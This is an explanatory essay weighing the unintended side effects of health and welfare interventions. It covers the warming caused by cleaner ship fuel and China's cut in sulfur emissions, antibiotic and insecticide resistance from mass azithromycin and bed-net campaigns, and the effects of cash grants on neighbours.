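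In one model, sulfate particles stay in the air for less than three days on average before rain washes them out or they settle. They cool the planet only while emissions continue, so their cooling effect ends within weeks of emissions being cut. Carbon dioxide accumulates, and much of what power stations emitted decades ago is still trapping heat. Temperatures take longer to respond to the loss of sulfate because the oceans warm slowly.

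In *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration*, Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that particles from human activity were cooling the Earth's surface by 0.4°C in 2019, hiding that much warming.

### The 2020 limit on ship fuel

To protect public health, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, lowered the maximum sulfur content of ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% on 1 January 2020. Ships' sulfur dioxide emissions fell by almost 80%, or about 8 million tonnes a year.

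Satellites soon showed fewer ship tracks, the bright lines that ships can leave in thin, low cloud above them. Gettelman, Christensen and colleagues report in *Has Reducing Ship Emissions Brought Forward Global Warming?* (2024) that most near-global estimates put the fall in visible tracks at 25 to 50%. Track counts are a poor measure of the lost cooling because exhaust can brighten a cloud without leaving a visible line.

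The rule was a known trade-off. Scientists had predicted the warming, so only its size could have come as a surprise. Sofiev and colleagues published their forecast almost two years before the rule took effect, and the Finnish Meteorological Institute (2018) announced it under a heading about "climate tradeoffs". Sofiev said in a press release from RIT, a university involved in the work, that cleaner fuel would speed up global warming by about 3%. Some climate modellers had forecast a much larger effect as early as 2009.

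### How much warming has the rule caused?

Climate scientists measure such effects as radiative forcing, the change something makes to the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it loses. Forcing is expressed in watts per square metre (W/m²), usually averaged over the whole planet. The Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight, and greenhouse gases are currently adding 0.4 to 0.5 W/m² of forcing per decade.

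Gettelman and colleagues ran climate models with and without the cut in ship sulfur. *Abrupt Reduction in Shipping Emission as an Inadvertent Geoengineering Termination Shock* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024) combined a model of the particles with satellite evidence of how clouds respond to them. *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2025) started from satellite measurements of how much sunlight the Earth absorbs. *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations* (Smith, Henry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether climate models treat ship exhaust realistically.

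| Study | Forcing, global average (W/m²) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Gettelman and colleagues | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.04°C by 2023, about 0.07°C eventually |
| Yuan and colleagues | about 0.14 | about 0.16°C, mostly in the 2020s |
| Smith and colleagues | 0.19 to 0.41 | no estimate |
| Hansen and colleagues | about 0.5 | most of 0.2°C by 2024 |

Yuan's team reported a forcing of 0.2 W/m², averaged over the oceans alone. Hansen and colleagues convert this to 0.14 W/m² for the whole planet, which is close to Gettelman's figure. Yuan's and Gettelman's studies differ more on temperature. Yuan's team put the ocean-only figure into a simple calculation that ignores heat sinking into the deep ocean. With 0.14 W/m², the same calculation would give about 0.11°C. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre also objected that Yuan's team had added its estimated warming to temperatures observed in 2020,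 which already included some of it.

Hansen's much larger estimate comes from working backwards. In 2020–2023 the North Pacific absorbed 3.2 W/m² more sunlight than in 2000–2010, and the North Atlantic 2.8 W/m² more. These regions cover 10.1% and 6.3% of the globe, so their contribution to the global average is

3.2 × 0.101 + 2.8 × 0.063 = 0.5 W/m²

This equals the effect of the shipping rule only if ships caused all of the darkening, or if the rule's effects in other oceans make up for the part ships did not cause. But warmer seas can also reduce cloud cover, and pollution from other sources fell after 2010 too. Gettelman and colleagues found that the changes in clouds were at least three times larger than shipping alone should have produced.

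Hansen and colleagues have some good replies. Absorption rose sharply in 2020, when a natural cycle in the Pacific should have lowered it. They also expect warming to reduce cloud mostly in the far south, whereas the largest changes were in the north. They argue that climate models underestimate how strongly a little pollution affects clouds in very clean air. These points support a larger effect than the models give, but they don't show that ships caused nearly all of the change.

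Smith and colleagues identified a reason why the models' estimates might be too low. Most of the models represent the sulfate particles in ship exhaust as at least 150 nanometres across, but measurements show that most are under 90. The same mass of sulfate makes eight times as many particles if their diameter is halved, and each particle may seed a cloud droplet. With the usual particle size, the team's model gave a forcing of 0.10 W/m². Smaller particles raised it to between 0.19 and 0.31, and assuming that more of the sulfur leaves the ship as particles raised it to 0.41.

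Eight of the ten estimates made with global climate models since 2018 rely on closely related assumptions about exhaust, so their agreement on roughly 0.1 W/m² could reflect a shared mistake. Satellite evidence suggests a higher figure. Smith and colleagues cite a study which found that the rule's effect in three cloudy regions, covering only 4.2% of the Earth's surface, was large enough to add 0.074 W/m² to the global average.

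Robert Wood (2026), an atmospheric scientist who reviewed the paper and had worked on Yuan's study, thought the result could be very important but doubted some of the physics. The model instantly mixes exhaust through a block of air more than 100 km wide, whereas a real plume spreads by about 2 km an hour. The model also makes clouds hold more water when ships pollute them, but measurements in one shipping lane showed the opposite. Another reviewer thought the conclusion might be too strong for a study using a single model.

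A forcing of 0.1 to 0.4 W/m² looks plausible. More years of satellite data will help, but the signal is small. In a simulation that Gettelman and colleagues examined, the Earth's energy balance varied naturally by about 0.47 W/m² from year to year, four times their estimate for the shipping rule.

### China's clean-up

China's campaign against air pollution has removed even more sulfur, cutting East Asian sulfur dioxide emissions by about 20 million tonnes a year, or 75%, since the early 2010s. Samset and colleagues estimated the effect with eight climate models, running each one ten times with strong pollution controls in East Asia and ten times with weak ones. In the models, the stronger controls warmed the planet by an average of 0.07°C, with a standard deviation of 0.05°C between models. One model gave 0.15°C of warming and another a slight cooling.

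Samset and colleagues filtered out natural variation and found that the rate of warming rose from 0.18°C per decade in 1980–2009 to about 0.25°C in 2010–2023. The Chinese clean-up could explain most of this increase, up to 0.05°C per decade. This effect should now fade, because East Asia has less than 10 million tonnes of annual emissions left to cut.

These results also weaken the case for the highest estimates of warming from the shipping rule. The Chinese clean-up warmed much of the North Pacific in the models, so it may have caused some of the darkening there that Hansen and colleagues attribute to ships. But if Gettelman's estimate is right, the shipping rule will eventually cause as much warming as China's clean-up with less than half the cut in sulfur. That would fit Hansen's view that pollution affects clouds more in clean ocean air.

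The latest annual assessment, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026), does not separate ships from other sources. It reports that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C by 2025 and was adding 0.27°C per decade. It attributes this pace to record greenhouse gas emissions and weaker cooling from particles. The accompanying IGCC brief for policymakers says this cooling fell by 10% in 2025 alone.

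### Lives saved by cleaner ship fuel

Sofiev and colleagues predicted that ship pollution would cause 403,300 early deaths from lung cancer and cardiovascular disease in 2020 without the rule and 266,300 with it. That is 137,000 fewer deaths a year, with a 95% range of 73,800 to 199,700. (One sentence in the paper gives 266,300 as the number of deaths avoided, but the detailed results show that it is the number remaining.) They also predicted 7.6 million fewer cases of childhood asthma. Asia would account for 80% of the reduction in deaths and Africa for 12%.

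The true uncertainty is wider than that range, because the result depends on how the risk of death rises with pollution. Sofiev and colleagues assumed that it rises in a straight line, but many other researchers use a curve that flattens as the air gets dirtier. For East Asia, the straight line gives 238,100 deaths a year from ship pollution without the rule, and the curve gives about 35,000. Worldwide, the curve implies that cleaner fuel prevents about 2.6% of the lung cancer and cardiovascular deaths caused by outdoor air pollution. That is roughly 38,000 deaths a year, based on the World Health Organization's total of 1.48 million such deaths in 2012.

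Evidence from after a sulfur limit is limited but encouraging. *Impact on Population Health of Baltic Shipping Emissions* compares emissions in 2014 and 2016, before and after a stricter limit took effect in the Baltic Sea, and estimates that the harm to health from shipping fell by at least a third. It uses real emissions data but still calculates deaths with a risk formula, because nobody can tell which deaths ship exhaust caused.

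### When would the rule do more harm than good?

The rule is harmful overall if the extra warming does more damage each year than the cleaner air prevents. Counting damage in deaths, or in losses that are equally bad, the break-even point is

harm per degree of warming = deaths avoided per year ÷ extra warming

If cleaner air avoids 137,000 deaths a year but adds 0.07°C of warming, each degree would have to cause the equivalent of about 2 million deaths a year to cancel the benefit. If every degree did equal harm, the 1.37°C of warming so far would be causing the equivalent of 2.7 million deaths a year. That seems too high, since it is close to the 3 million deaths that the World Health Organization attributed to all outdoor air pollution in 2012.

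The rule's net benefit is less certain under less favourable assumptions. If the forcing is 0.41 W/m² and the temperature responds as in Gettelman's calculation, the eventual warming is about 0.24°C. If the rule also prevents only 38,000 deaths a year, the break-even point falls to about 160,000 deaths a year per degree of eventual warming, or 220,000 per degree of the warming so far. Floods, failed harvests and heatwaves could plausibly do that much harm. The rule has probably done more good than harm, but that conclusion depends as much on how many lives it saves as on the disputed physics of clouds.

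The warming in this comparison would have appeared whenever ships stopped burning dirty fuel, as they will have to if the world gives up fossil fuels, but the comparison attributes it to the rule. Hansen and colleagues call sulfur cooling a "Faustian bargain" because the warming it hides appears once the pollution stops.

If ships would otherwise have switched in 2050, the rule brings the warming forward by 30 years, and after 2050 temperatures with and without it gradually converge. If the world is still warming at that point, the rule barely affects the eventual peak. However, it also saves lives only during those 30 years, about 4.1 million on Sofiev's main estimate. The break-even harm per degree therefore stays roughly the same, but the total harm and benefit are both smaller because neither continues indefinitely.

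Keeping the dirty fuel would have given people more time to adapt to a warmer climate, but more people would have died from pollution every year. Like solar geoengineering, it would have masked warming without removing the cause.

Even if the rule is better than no rule, a strict sulfur limit near land and a looser one far out at sea might have been better still. Most of the people harmed by ship exhaust live near coasts and busy ports, while much of the cooling comes from clouds over the open ocean, so separate limits might have saved many of the same lives and kept more of the cooling. But sulfate can drift for days, so some of the pollution would still have reached people, and regulators would have been choosing to allow pollution in order to cool the planet.

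## Drug and insecticide resistance from mass health campaigns

Campaigns that use the same drug or insecticide across whole populations promote resistance. Each round kills the most susceptible bacteria or mosquitoes and leaves the others to breed, so the drug or insecticide gradually works less well. The campaign saves lives at once, but treatments may fail years later, including for people who never took part. Resistance is slower to appear and harder to trace than the side effect of cleaner ship fuel, which scientists could forecast and partly measure from space.

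### How mass treatment breeds resistance

Suppose 100 children carry pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, and three of them have a strain that resists a certain antibiotic. Everyone takes the antibiotic, and it clears the bacteria from 90% of the other 97. About ten children still carry susceptible bacteria and three carry resistant ones, so the resistant share has risen from 3% to about 24% without any new mutation. The resistant bacteria also face less competition and can spread to the children whose bacteria the drug cleared.

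Treating one sick child with antibiotics also favours resistant bacteria, but susceptible bacteria soon return from untreated people nearby. A mass campaign leaves fewer untreated people, and most of the people it treats aren't ill. But resistance often makes bacteria grow slightly more slowly without the drug, so the resistant share should fall after a campaign ends. Barnsley, Coldiron and colleagues (2026) warn in *Azithromycin mass drug administration to reduce childhood mortality in humanitarian crises* that this doesn't always happen, and resistance may become permanent.

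Resistant bacteria also spread to parents, neighbours and other villages, harming people who got nothing from the campaign. If resistance spreads equally to treated and untreated villages, a trial that compares them will find no difference in resistance and miss the harm. The study of carbon leakage among French manufacturers had the same limitation.

### Azithromycin and child deaths

Azithromycin is an antibiotic in the macrolide class. Health workers had given out more than 600 million doses against trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, and there were signs that fewer children died in the places they treated. The MORDOR trial tested whether the drug reduced child deaths in Niger, Malawi and Tanzania. *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (Keenan, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 1,533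 communities to azithromycin or a placebo. Every child aged 1 to 59 months, ill or not, was offered a single dose every six months, four times in all.

| Country | Deaths per 1,000 children a year on placebo | Fall in deaths with azithromycin | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 27.5 | 18.1% | 10.0 to 25.5% |
| Malawi | 9.6 | 5.7% | −9.7 to 18.9% |
| Tanzania | 5.5 | 3.4% | −21.2 to 23.0% |
| All three | 16.5 | 13.5% | 6.7 to 19.8% |

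Only Niger's result is statistically significant on its own, though the differences between countries could be due to chance. Keenan and colleagues wrote that resistance "could curb or even reverse" the benefit, but the estimated benefit grew during the trial, from 7% in the first six months to 22% in the last six.

The AVENIR trial tested azithromycin again in about 3,000 communities in Niger between 2020 and 2023. *Azithromycin to Reduce Mortality* (O'Brien, Arzika and colleagues, 2024) reports 11.9 deaths per 1,000 children a year where all children under five received the drug and 13.9 on placebo, a fall of 14%. In a third group of communities, only infants under one received the drug, and their death rate was only 6% lower than on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

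Fewer infants died when older children also took azithromycin. CIDRAP's *Trial supports mass azithromycin distribution to all kids under 5* gives the infants' death rate as 18.5 per 1,000 a year, compared with 22.3 where only infants were treated. Infants took the drug in both groups, so the difference suggests that treating older children stops them from passing on infections. Some of the benefit, like some of the harm, therefore reaches people other than the treated child.

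Other trials have been less encouraging:

- In Mali, Haidara, Adubra and colleagues (2025), in *Mass Azithromycin Provision for Infants in Mali and Survival*, gave infants azithromycin twice a year, four times a year or not at all. The death rates were 11.8, 11.3 and 11.9 per 1,000 a year.
- In Burkina Faso, *Integration of azithromycin mass administration to 1–11-month-old children* (2026) reports 2.6 deaths per 1,000 a year among treated infants and 2.5 on placebo.
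- Another trial in Burkina Faso treated all children under five. Deaths were 18% lower, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.
- A trial in Mali and Burkina Faso added azithromycin to the malaria drugs that children already receive in the rainy season, and found no extra benefit.

Treating only infants looks ineffective. Treating all children under five probably works where many children die of infections, but the benefit may shrink as other programmes make those deaths rarer.

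### How much resistance has the drug caused?

*Macrolide Resistance in MORDOR I* (Doan, Arzika and colleagues, 2019) reports on 30 communities in Niger after two years of treatment or placebo. In treated communities, 12.3% of pneumococcus samples were resistant to macrolides, compared with 2.9% in placebo communities. Penicillin resistance was no higher in treated communities.

*Selection of Macrolide and Non-Macrolide Resistance with Mass Azithromycin Distribution* (Doan, Worden and colleagues, 2020) reports later results from the same villages. After both three and four years, the guts of children in treated villages contained about seven times as much genetic material for macrolide resistance as those of children in untreated villages. After three years, they also contained about twice as much for resistance to beta-lactams, the family that includes penicillin and the antibiotics that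 doctors in the region prescribe most. The same bacteria often carry genes for resistance to different drugs, so using one drug can favour resistance to the others. But by the fourth year, the differences for non-macrolide drugs were no longer statistically clear.

The effect on gut bacteria was much smaller in the AVENIR trial. In *Mass azithromycin distribution and antibiotic resistance in the gut and nasopharynx*, Doan, Yan and colleagues (2026) found 16% more macrolide resistance in the gut where all children under five received the drug, and no detectable increase in resistance to other drugs. They estimated that resistance in the nose and throat doubled, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or a fivefold rise.

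Doan's team thinks the gap is smaller because resistance was already more common in the region, which left less room for the campaign to add to it. Resistant bacteria may also have spread from treated villages to placebo ones, which would make the campaign look safer than it was.

How long resistance lasts is just as important. *Impact of azithromycin mass drug administration on the antibiotic-resistant gut microbiome* cites a Tanzanian study in which the resistant share of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, rose from 16% to 61% in the month after treatment and fell to 31% by six months. Barnsley and colleagues describe a study in Niger in which gut resistance was about twice as high six months after the last round as it was after eighteen months. In Malawi, 15 to 30% of children carried resistant pneumococcus three and a half years after the MORDOR trial, including children too young to have taken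 part, but the level had been similar before the trial, so azithromycin may have had little to do with it.

### Why the World Health Organization limits treatment to infants

In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that countries in sub-Saharan Africa consider giving azithromycin twice a year to children aged 1 to 11 months. It applies where more than 60 in 1,000 babies die before their first birthday, or more than 80 in 1,000 children die before their fifth. WHO said countries should also monitor deaths, side effects and resistance, and strengthen their other child health programmes. It advised against universal use in poorer countries, according to CIDRAP's *WHO recommends targeted approach for mass distribution of azithromycin* (2020).

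WHO limited azithromycin treatment to infants because they seemed to benefit most and because treating fewer children should cause less resistance. Only about a fifth of the children in the MORDOR trial were under one, so this limit removes most of the doses. It also seems to reduce resistance. *Analysis of antimicrobial resistance in the LAKANA trial of azithromycin administration* (Alber et al., 2026) found macrolide resistance in 14.5% of pneumococcus samples from young children in Malian villages where infants had received the drug twice a year, compared with 13.4% in placebo villages. There was also no marked difference in resistance among older children who had not taken the drug.

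But no trial had tested the infants-only approach when WHO recommended it, and trials since then have found no clear benefit. Limiting treatment to infants to avoid harm may therefore have removed most of the benefit. *Optimizing the Number of Child Deaths Averted with Mass Azithromycin Distribution* estimates that treatment averted 729 deaths in Niger during the MORDOR trial, only 297 of them among infants.

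WHO meant the guideline to last two or three years, but Barnsley and colleagues still described it as current in July 2026. A notice dated 29 April and attributed to WHO (2026) announced work on an update. Niger, Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali are introducing treatment for all children under five without waiting for the update. Babalola (2026) reports in *15.7m children reached across Northern States under SARMAAN* that Nigeria's programme had reached 15.76 million children by September.

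### Deaths averted now and deaths from resistance later

The AVENIR result implies 2 fewer deaths a year for every 1,000 children treated, or 2,000 for every million. To cancel that, resistance would have to cause as many deaths, at any time and among anyone. A rough way to estimate the cost is

extra deaths per year = serious infections treated with macrolides × rise in the resistant share × extra risk of death when the drug fails

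Suppose that each year 100,000 people in the region where those million children live get a serious infection that doctors treat with a macrolide. If the campaign makes another 10% of these infections resistant, and a failed drug raises the risk of death by 2 percentage points, the added resistance would kill 100,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 200 people a year.

After a one-year campaign, that harm exceeds the benefit only if resistance stays at this level for more than ten years. A ten-year campaign in which resistance levels off early averts 20,000 deaths, and resistance would have to last a century to cancel that benefit. The balance therefore depends heavily on whether resistance keeps climbing. Tom Lietman, one of the AVENIR investigators, expects it to level off because treated children leave the programme at five and untreated babies join. The evidence fits this so far. *Prolonged mass azithromycin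 distributions and macrolide resistance determinants among preschool children* (Arzika, Abdou and colleagues, 2024) found no more gut resistance after five years of treatment than after two or three, though the study had no placebo group for the whole period.

Another rough check is to scale down a global estimate. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (2026) speculatively estimates that using 10% fewer antibiotics worldwide would prevent about 38,000 deaths from resistance a year, or 110,000 if the cuts fell on the drugs most closely linked to resistance. Treating 15 million children twice a year takes about 22 million standard daily doses, roughly 0.05% of the more than 40 billion taken worldwide each year. In proportion, the treatment would cause about 200 deaths a year, or 600 using the higher estimate. It would avert 30,000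 if it worked as well as in the AVENIR trial.

A dose given as part of treating a whole village at once may cause much more harm through resistance than an average dose, and the harm will be greater where people can't get alternative drugs. But even if the higher estimate of this harm is ten times too low, the campaign's benefits still far exceed it. The net effect is less certain to be positive where child mortality is low, because the benefit is smaller there and the harm from resistance may not be.

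Resistance may make later rounds of azithromycin less able to prevent child deaths. The drug may also stop working for patients with other diseases. Barnsley and colleagues list whooping cough, diphtheria, cholera and typhoid among the illnesses that doctors treat with macrolides, the class that includes azithromycin, and their treatment guidelines offer only one other antibiotic for whooping cough. Kong and So (2025) note in *Mass drug administration trials of azithromycin* that WHO puts azithromycin in its "Watch" group, which contains antibiotics with a higher risk of resistance.

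### Bed nets and resistant mosquitoes

The main worry about bed nets is that resistance makes them less effective. Samir Bhatt and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2015 that malaria control had averted 663 million cases in Africa since 2000, about 450 million (68%) of them through insecticide-treated nets. Until recently, nearly all of these nets relied on pyrethroids, which kill mosquitoes quickly and are safe enough for a child to sleep beside.

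Mosquitoes resist pyrethroids mainly through changes in the nerve protein these insecticides act on, or by making more of the enzymes that break them down. The older insecticide DDT acts on the same protein, so DDT spraying in the mid-twentieth century had already favoured some of these mutations. Farmers then sprayed pyrethroids on cotton and vegetables, and the chemicals washed into the pools where mosquitoes breed. Researchers found resistant malaria mosquitoes in Côte d'Ivoire in the early 1990s, before mass net distribution began. In Burkina Faso, Abdoulaye Diabaté and colleagues found more resistance in cotton-growing areas than in areas where farmers used little insecticide.

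Treated nets also contributed to insecticide resistance. In Kenya, mosquitoes became less susceptible in villages that were testing treated nets and curtains, and resistance spread across much of Africa as governments and charities handed out hundreds of millions of nets. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the resistance came from farming. That share matters because only the resistance that nets cause counts as a harm of using them. If farming would have produced most of it anyway, resistance is mainly a limit on how well nets work rather than a harm they cause.

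Resistance has reduced the effect of nets less than laboratory tests might suggest. In a WHO-coordinated study in four African countries and India, Immo Kleinschmidt and colleagues found that people who slept under nets got less malaria than those who didn't, even where mosquitoes were resistant. Areas with more resistance also did not have more malaria. A net is still a physical barrier, and the insecticide can weaken a mosquito without killing it right away. However, Thomas Churcher and colleagues combined experiments with a model of malaria transmission and predicted that even modest resistance would increase malaria cases, partly because nets that kill fewer mosquitoes protect neighbours less.

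### Nets with a second ingredient

Trials of newer nets show how much malaria the standard ones now fail to prevent. Jacklin Mosha and colleagues compared four kinds of net in an area of Tanzania where mosquitoes were highly resistant to pyrethroids. After two years, 45.8% of children with standard nets had malaria parasites in their blood, versus 25.6% of those whose nets also contained chlorfenapyr, an insecticide that disrupts a mosquito's energy supply. Nets with piperonyl butoxide, which blocks the enzymes that break down pyrethroids, helped in the first year but had no clear advantage by the end of the second.

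In Benin, Manfred Accrombessi and colleagues found 0.56 malaria cases per child a year with chlorfenapyr nets and 1.03 with standard nets. In both countries, nets with pyriproxyfen, which makes mosquitoes infertile, did not significantly outperform standard nets. WHO recommended chlorfenapyr nets in 2023. Some of their advantage may come just from having two insecticides, so the difference in cases may overstate the harm resistance has done.

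Mosquitoes could become resistant to chlorfenapyr, as they have to pyrethroids. Magellan Tchouakui and colleagues reported in 2023 that some *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes in central and west Africa had become less susceptible to it, while another major malaria mosquito, *Anopheles funestus*, had not. These are early laboratory signs and do not show that chlorfenapyr-treated nets are failing. There is also some reason for hope, because some of the enzymes that protect mosquitoes from pyrethroids convert chlorfenapyr into its toxic form, which makes those mosquitoes easier to kill with it.

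WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* estimates that there were 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, and that malaria control prevented about a million deaths. It also lists 48 countries with confirmed resistance to pyrethroid insecticides. Resistance to malaria drugs is spreading too, and partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the standard treatment, is confirmed or suspected in at least eight African countries.

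### How charity evaluators adjust for resistance

The best evidence that treated nets save lives comes from trials that mostly took place before resistance was widespread. Together, these trials found that the nets reduced child deaths by about 17%. GiveWell lowers the expected effect to allow for resistance where the nets will be distributed, and raises it for newer nets because they work better there.

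Suppose a charity can avert a death for $4,000 if nets work as well as they did in the trials. If resistance removes a quarter of the effect (an offset share of 25%), child deaths fall by about 13% and the cost per death averted rises to $5,333. The nets then do less good per dollar but are still beneficial overall.

This adjustment accounts for how much past spraying, farming and net campaigns have reduced the effectiveness of today's nets, but leaves out the effect of today's nets on future ones. The omission may be small for pyrethroids, since resistance is already so common that one more net changes little. It could be larger for chlorfenapyr, which still works and could become less effective as resistance spreads.

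### Can resistance make a campaign do net harm?

No one has shown that resistance made a bed net or azithromycin campaign harmful overall. This would be hard to show for nets, because even if mosquitoes became completely resistant, a treated net would protect people about as well as an untreated one, which is still better than no net. Lost effectiveness can cancel an insecticide's benefit, but it can't by itself leave people worse off than if nobody had ever used the insecticide. A single wasteful campaign could still do harm by using up the effectiveness of an insecticide or drug that others would have put to better use.

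In the 1950s and 1960s, health authorities in several countries, including Brazil and Cambodia, added the malaria drug chloroquine to table salt. Whole populations took small, irregular doses, which make resistance more likely to develop. Resistant parasites appeared in Southeast Asia and South America around that time, and the Asian strain had reached East Africa by the late 1970s. Chloroquine was then the main malaria treatment in Africa, and child deaths from malaria rose sharply in parts of Senegal when it began to fail. If the salt brought resistance forward by even a few years, it could have caused more deaths than it prevented, mostly among children who had never eaten it. But people were also taking huge amounts of chloroquine as ordinary medicine, so resistance might have come just as soon without the salt.

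The usual trial results would not reveal such a reversal. If azithromycin merely stopped working, death rates in treated and placebo villages would converge. To find out whether it was doing net harm, researchers would have to count deaths at all ages, over many years, in and around treated areas, and compare them with deaths in regions too far away for resistant bacteria to have reached. They would also need to know how often macrolides fail in sick patients, since nearly all the resistance data come from healthy carriers. The AVENIR II trial is now collecting samples from children who come to clinics with respiratory and gut infections, which should give the first evidence of whether the resistance is making anyone ill.

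## Effects on people who were not treated: neighbours, population size and growth

Cash grants affect people who never received them. A family with more money may bring business to its neighbours or drive up the prices they pay. Ordinary trials can miss these effects, as they can miss the spread of antibiotic resistance, so economists have had to design different trials to measure them. Programmes that save lives affect even more people, because they can change how many people share a country's land, schools and jobs. Whether such a change is good or bad depends on values as well as facts.

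### How a grant reaches the neighbours

The charity GiveDirectly sends about $1,000 by mobile phone to poor households in Africa and lets them spend it however they like. The money can affect neighbours in four ways:

- Recipients spend it locally, so shopkeepers and their workers earn more.
- If shops can't easily get more stock, prices rise for everyone.
- Recipients share the money with friends and relatives.
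- Neighbours feel envious, or poorer by comparison.

Even small effects on neighbours matter, because neighbours outnumber recipients. In the main Kenyan study, there were about four nearby households without a grant for each one that got a grant. If all five spent the same at first and the recipient's spending rose by 13%, a 3.25% fall in spending by each of the other four would cancel the gain.

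If a grant raises a recipient's spending by $100 and lowers a neighbour's by $20, researchers who compare the two will find a difference of $120 and overestimate the grant's benefit. They can detect the neighbour's loss by comparing non-recipients in treated villages with similar people in untreated ones, but only if the effects stop at the village boundary. That condition may not hold in the part of Kenya where GiveDirectly worked, because the average household there lived within 2 km of seven other villages.

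Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, solved much of this problem by randomising twice. They divided 653 villages into 68 areas. In 33 randomly chosen areas, two thirds of the villages would get grants, and in the other 35, one third would. They then picked the villages at random, and every household in those villages with a thatched roof, a sign of poverty, received about $1,000. Some untreated villages therefore had many treated villages around them and others had few. Neither kind received any money, so a systematic difference between them must come from grants to other people.

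The grants reached more than 10,500 households and equalled more than 15% of the treated villages' annual economic output. About eighteen months after payments began, non-recipients were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, about the same gain as recipients. Their extra income came mostly from wages. They had not borrowed or drawn down their savings, and recipients had given them very little. Prices rose by 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when payments were at their highest. Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar of grants generated about $2.50 of local economic activity.

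Such a large gain with so little inflation is surprising. Egger and colleagues suggest it was possible because many businesses had time to spare. The typical shop or workshop had one worker, and the average business outside farming saw fewer than two customers an hour. A miller who spends half the day waiting for customers can grind more maize without buying another mill or charging more.

The estimate of $2.50 is imprecise, and its 95% range includes $1, roughly what one would expect if neighbours had gained nothing. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, but an independent reanalysis that GiveWell paid for found no major problems. The design also can't detect an effect that reached every village in the study regardless of how heavily its area was treated.

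Most of the neighbours' gain went to people who were already better off. According to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), households that were too well off to qualify spent $411 more a year, while poor households that received no cash spent only $21 more, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

### Studies that found losses

An earlier trial in Kenya, by Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro, found that GiveDirectly's grants left neighbours worse off. Non-recipients in treated villages spent 4% less than people in untreated villages after nine months, and 16% less after three years. But Haushofer and Shapiro surveyed only non-recipients with thatched roofs, the group that gained little in the later study. They also assumed that grants had no effect on untreated villages about a kilometre away. If those villages gained, non-recipients in treated villages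 would look worse off than they were.

GiveWell found six papers that tried to measure how GiveDirectly's large grants affected neighbours' spending. Four reported no effect or a small loss. The other two reported gains, but both came from the experiment by Egger and colleagues, so the evidence for a gain comes from one set of villages.

Haushofer, Shapiro and James Reisinger used data from the earlier Kenyan trial and found that people became less satisfied with their lives when their neighbours received money. This drop was larger than the gain from receiving the same amount themselves. Egger and colleagues found no comparable harm, though inequality in what villagers owned rose slightly.

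The most worrying evidence comes from the Philippines, where the government makes regular payments to poor families with children. Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* that the payments raised the price of perishable foods in some markets. Among young children whose families did not receive the payments, stunting (being very short for one's age, usually because of poor nutrition or repeated illness) rose by 11 percentage points, or 34%. The effect was worse in remote villages and was still present two and a half years after the programme began.

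According to a World Bank presentation about the study, the foods that became more expensive were also rich in protein. Traders can bring in more rice when demand rises, but fish and eggs are harder to transport before they spoil. GiveWell reports that the prices of such foods rose by 6 to 8% in the remotest villages with the most recipients.

Stephen Kidd of the consultancy Development Pathways argues that the harm to other children outweighed the benefit to recipients' children, so the programme may have increased stunting overall. If the 11-point rise in stunting was a 34% increase, about 32% of the children would have been stunted without the programme. In a village where three children miss out for each one who benefits, even ending stunting among recipients' children would not quite make up for the harm. Where half the children benefit, a fall of 11 points among them would offset it.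 But the harm was concentrated in villages with many recipients, so one can't apply the 11-point rise to the whole country.

A likely reason the Kenyan and Philippine results differ is that local suppliers could respond to higher demand more easily in Kenya. The Kenyan villages were close together, with a main road and many markets nearby, whereas the worst effects in the Philippines were in isolated places. The amount of money does not explain the difference. An earlier version of the Philippine study, *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Nonbeneficiary Children*, reports that payments raised total income by 15% in a village with a typical share of recipients, similar to the increase in Kenya. *Evaluating the 10-year Impacts of Conditional Cash Transfers on Early Childhood Health*, from the research organisation IPA, describes a follow-up of 1,300 Philippine children that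 could show whether the damage lasted.

### Infant deaths and GiveWell's new estimate

For *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025), Walker, Shankar and colleagues returned to the Kenyan villages and collected records of more than 100,000 births. In households that received grants, deaths before the age of one fell by 48%, from about 40 per 1,000 births to 21. The fall was largest when families received money in the month of the birth. Money that arrived before the pregnancy made no detectable difference. Women in recipient households worked about half as many hours around the birth, and more of them gave birth in hospital.

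Grants to nearby villages contributed to the fall in deaths among recipients' babies. The grants had no overall effect on deaths among babies in households too well off to qualify, although deaths may have fallen among the poorest of these households. So far, the Kenyan data show no harm to neighbours' children like the harm seen in the Philippines.

GiveWell used to include a small loss to neighbours in its model of cash grants. In November 2024 it replaced this with a large gain. It started from the $2.50 multiplier and reduced it in four steps, which for Kenya are

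2.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.67

The first reduction, to 70%, removes the gain to recipients, which GiveWell counts separately. The second reflects doubts about the result, the third allows for differences between the study and GiveDirectly's current programme, and the last gives less weight to gains for richer neighbours. After all four reductions, GiveWell values the neighbours' gain at about two thirds of the recipients' gain, compared with 175% without the last three. It describes these reductions as speculative.

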